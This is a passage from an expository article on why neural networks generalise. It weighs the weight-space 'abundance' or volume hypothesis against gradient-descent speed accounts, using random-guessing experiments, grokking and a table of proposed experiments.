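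The small division table at the start gave ten entries and left ten blank. Each blank has five possible answers, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways to fill them all in, and only one of them is division. If all were equally common among the networks that fit the given entries, a random one of those networks would almost never divide correctly. For most fitting networks to divide correctly, division would have to take up more of the weight space than the other 9,765,624 possibilities put together.

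That could happen if the design of neural networks strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and others have argued for such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) and in earlier work. The bias would also remove an apparent conflict with the conjecture, mentioned by Pearce and colleagues, that there are many more ways to memorise than to generalise. Memorising functions can be far more numerous and still take up less space in total than the rule, if each of them is rare enough.

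A short calculation shows why abundance would be enough. Suppose a share q of the weight space computes the right function, and so fits any training set without errors. A network that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits n random examples with probability below 0.95ⁿ. If q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, the bad networks that fit 1,440 examples take up, on average, at most about a hundredth as much of the weight space as the good ones. A network picked at random from all those that fit the examples will then almost certainly be more than 95% accurate. The total number of weights affects the calculation only through q.

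Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this type for networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and the network being fitted has a larger width W and depth D. The small network can be placed inside the large one in a huge number of ways, because most of the other weights can take almost any value so long as the extra neurons don't disturb it. For a random choice among the large networks that fit n examples, the error is roughly

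$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the top of the fraction is 200,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

The result also covers training sets with some wrong labels. In the proof, Madhow and Wang extend the small network with a part that stores the exceptions, much as the networks of Power and colleagues stored both a rule and wrong answers. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the share of wrong labels, e, grows. At width W, the bound on the error is about W × e, so at a width of 1,000 it is only useful when fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

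### Training by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis directly. In a method they call Guess and Check, they drew every weight of a network at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified the training set correctly. The networks were versions of LeNet, an early image classifier, with over 10,000 weights, and had to tell apart two classes of picture, such as two handwritten digits.

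The training sets had between 2 and 32 pictures, because the number of guesses needed rises quickly with each added picture. If a random network's answer for each picture were a coin toss, fitting 16 pictures would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. Such small training sets are still a fair test, since networks of this size could fit them and still misclassify 10,000 test pictures. Guess and Check found networks that did well on new pictures, and Chiang and colleagues reported that they were about as accurate as networks trained by gradient descent.

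Chiang and colleagues made that comparison only between networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They noted that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better, because most of the networks found by guessing had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from the same wide range of weights that they used for guessing. With starting weights this large, a network is very confident as soon as its answers are right. The loss is then tiny, so training practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7:

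| Method | Average accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The range of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

The table partly supports both sides. A random network that fits 16 pictures is right far more often than the 50% expected from chance, even though finding it involved no race or gradient. By this measure, abundance accounts for about 70% of the improvement over chance and gradient descent for the rest. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by guessing, it improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted the training set.

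Gradient descent generalised better in wider networks, but guessing stayed about the same, so the benefit of width in these experiments came from training. Greater depth made guessing worse, and gradient descent either got worse too or stayed the same, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the design of the network.

### When does gradient descent matter?

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that abundance can fail completely as an explanation. They studied the task of filling in a matrix with a simple hidden structure from a limited set of measurements, using a product of several weight matrices. Guessing weights at random gets worse as width increases, until it is no better than ignoring the training data, but improves with depth until it is perfect. The depth result assumes a linear model and suitably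 scaled random weights. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in every case.

This doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang's result, although wide random networks generalise in one result and not in the other. Alexander and colleagues fix the amount of data and let the width grow. In Madhow and Wang's bound, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, so with a fixed amount of data the guarantee eventually becomes useless. Whether abundance is enough therefore depends on the amount of data relative to the network's size.

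Pakman (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. Drawing random networks until one fits a larger training set would take too long, so the study used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The networks' weights could take only two values. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which may explain why earlier studies that used different amounts of data disagreed.

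Trained networks also provide evidence. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far a network's weights can move in random directions before its predictions change noticeably. The volume of this region was smaller around networks that had overfitted than around those that generalised well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a similar finding from 2020, in which adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set led to solutions with much smaller volumes. These correlations do not show whether a solution's volume caused the network to reach it.

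### Could abundance explain speed?

Differences in abundance between solutions are far too large to translate directly into differences in the time training takes to find them. Abundance would determine that time if gradient descent were a blind search, but it clearly isn't one. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a small language model, Pythia 31M, from its random starting distribution is one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros, yet training routinely finds such a network. The time that Song and Ye's networks took to fit random labels also rules out a blind search.

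Abundance also fails to explain why a grokking network memorises first and switches to the rule later. If the rule takes up more of the weight space, a random search should find it first. If memorising takes up more, abundance explains the first stage but not the later switch. It could explain both if training first finds whatever is common near its starting point and only later reaches what is common overall. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on the course of training, which the hypothesis was meant to avoid.

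Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training picks solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which volume determines which region of low loss a network ends up in. Volume, like efficiency in the account of Varma and colleagues, may then help determine where training ends up, but it does little to explain when training gets there.

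Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold between two solutions by altering a gradient, without changing the solutions' volumes. A defender of the speed-race account can cite this as a case where speed mattered and abundance couldn't have. But the guessing experiments show that generalisation alone is not evidence of a race, at least on small and easy tasks.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

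Each row of the table compares the speed-race account with one alternative. The volume hypothesis is easiest to test on a very small division table. Uniform random guessing would take about 10 million draws to fit ten entries for the prime 5, but more than 10¹⁷ to fit half the division table for the prime 7.

| Experiment | Expected if speed decides | Expected on the alternative | Result so far |
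|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model that can't fit random labels | No delay | One improvement, two measures: a delay is possible | Delay in the linear model |
| Plot held-out loss instead of accuracy | High or rising while the network memorises | One improvement, two measures: a steady fall | Steady fall in the linear model; a rise and then a fall in grokking runs |
| Change the output scale, measuring T_mem and T_gen each time | A delay only where T_mem is shorter | Fixed features first: a larger scale can create a delay without changing the order of the times | The delay grows with the scale; comparison with T_mem still needed |
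| Widen the network but keep its features changing at the same speed | Delays begin once T_mem falls below T_gen | Fixed features first: extra width alone creates no delay | Open |
| Slow the readout without changing T_mem or T_gen | No change in whether there is a delay | Representation and readout: a shorter delay | Open, and may be impossible to arrange |
| Slow one mechanism by altering its gradient | The preferred solution can change | Abundance: the same solution as before | The threshold doubled in the Markov-chain task |
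| Draw random networks until one fits half of a small division table | No reason to expect the rule | Abundance: most of the fitting networks can divide | Open |
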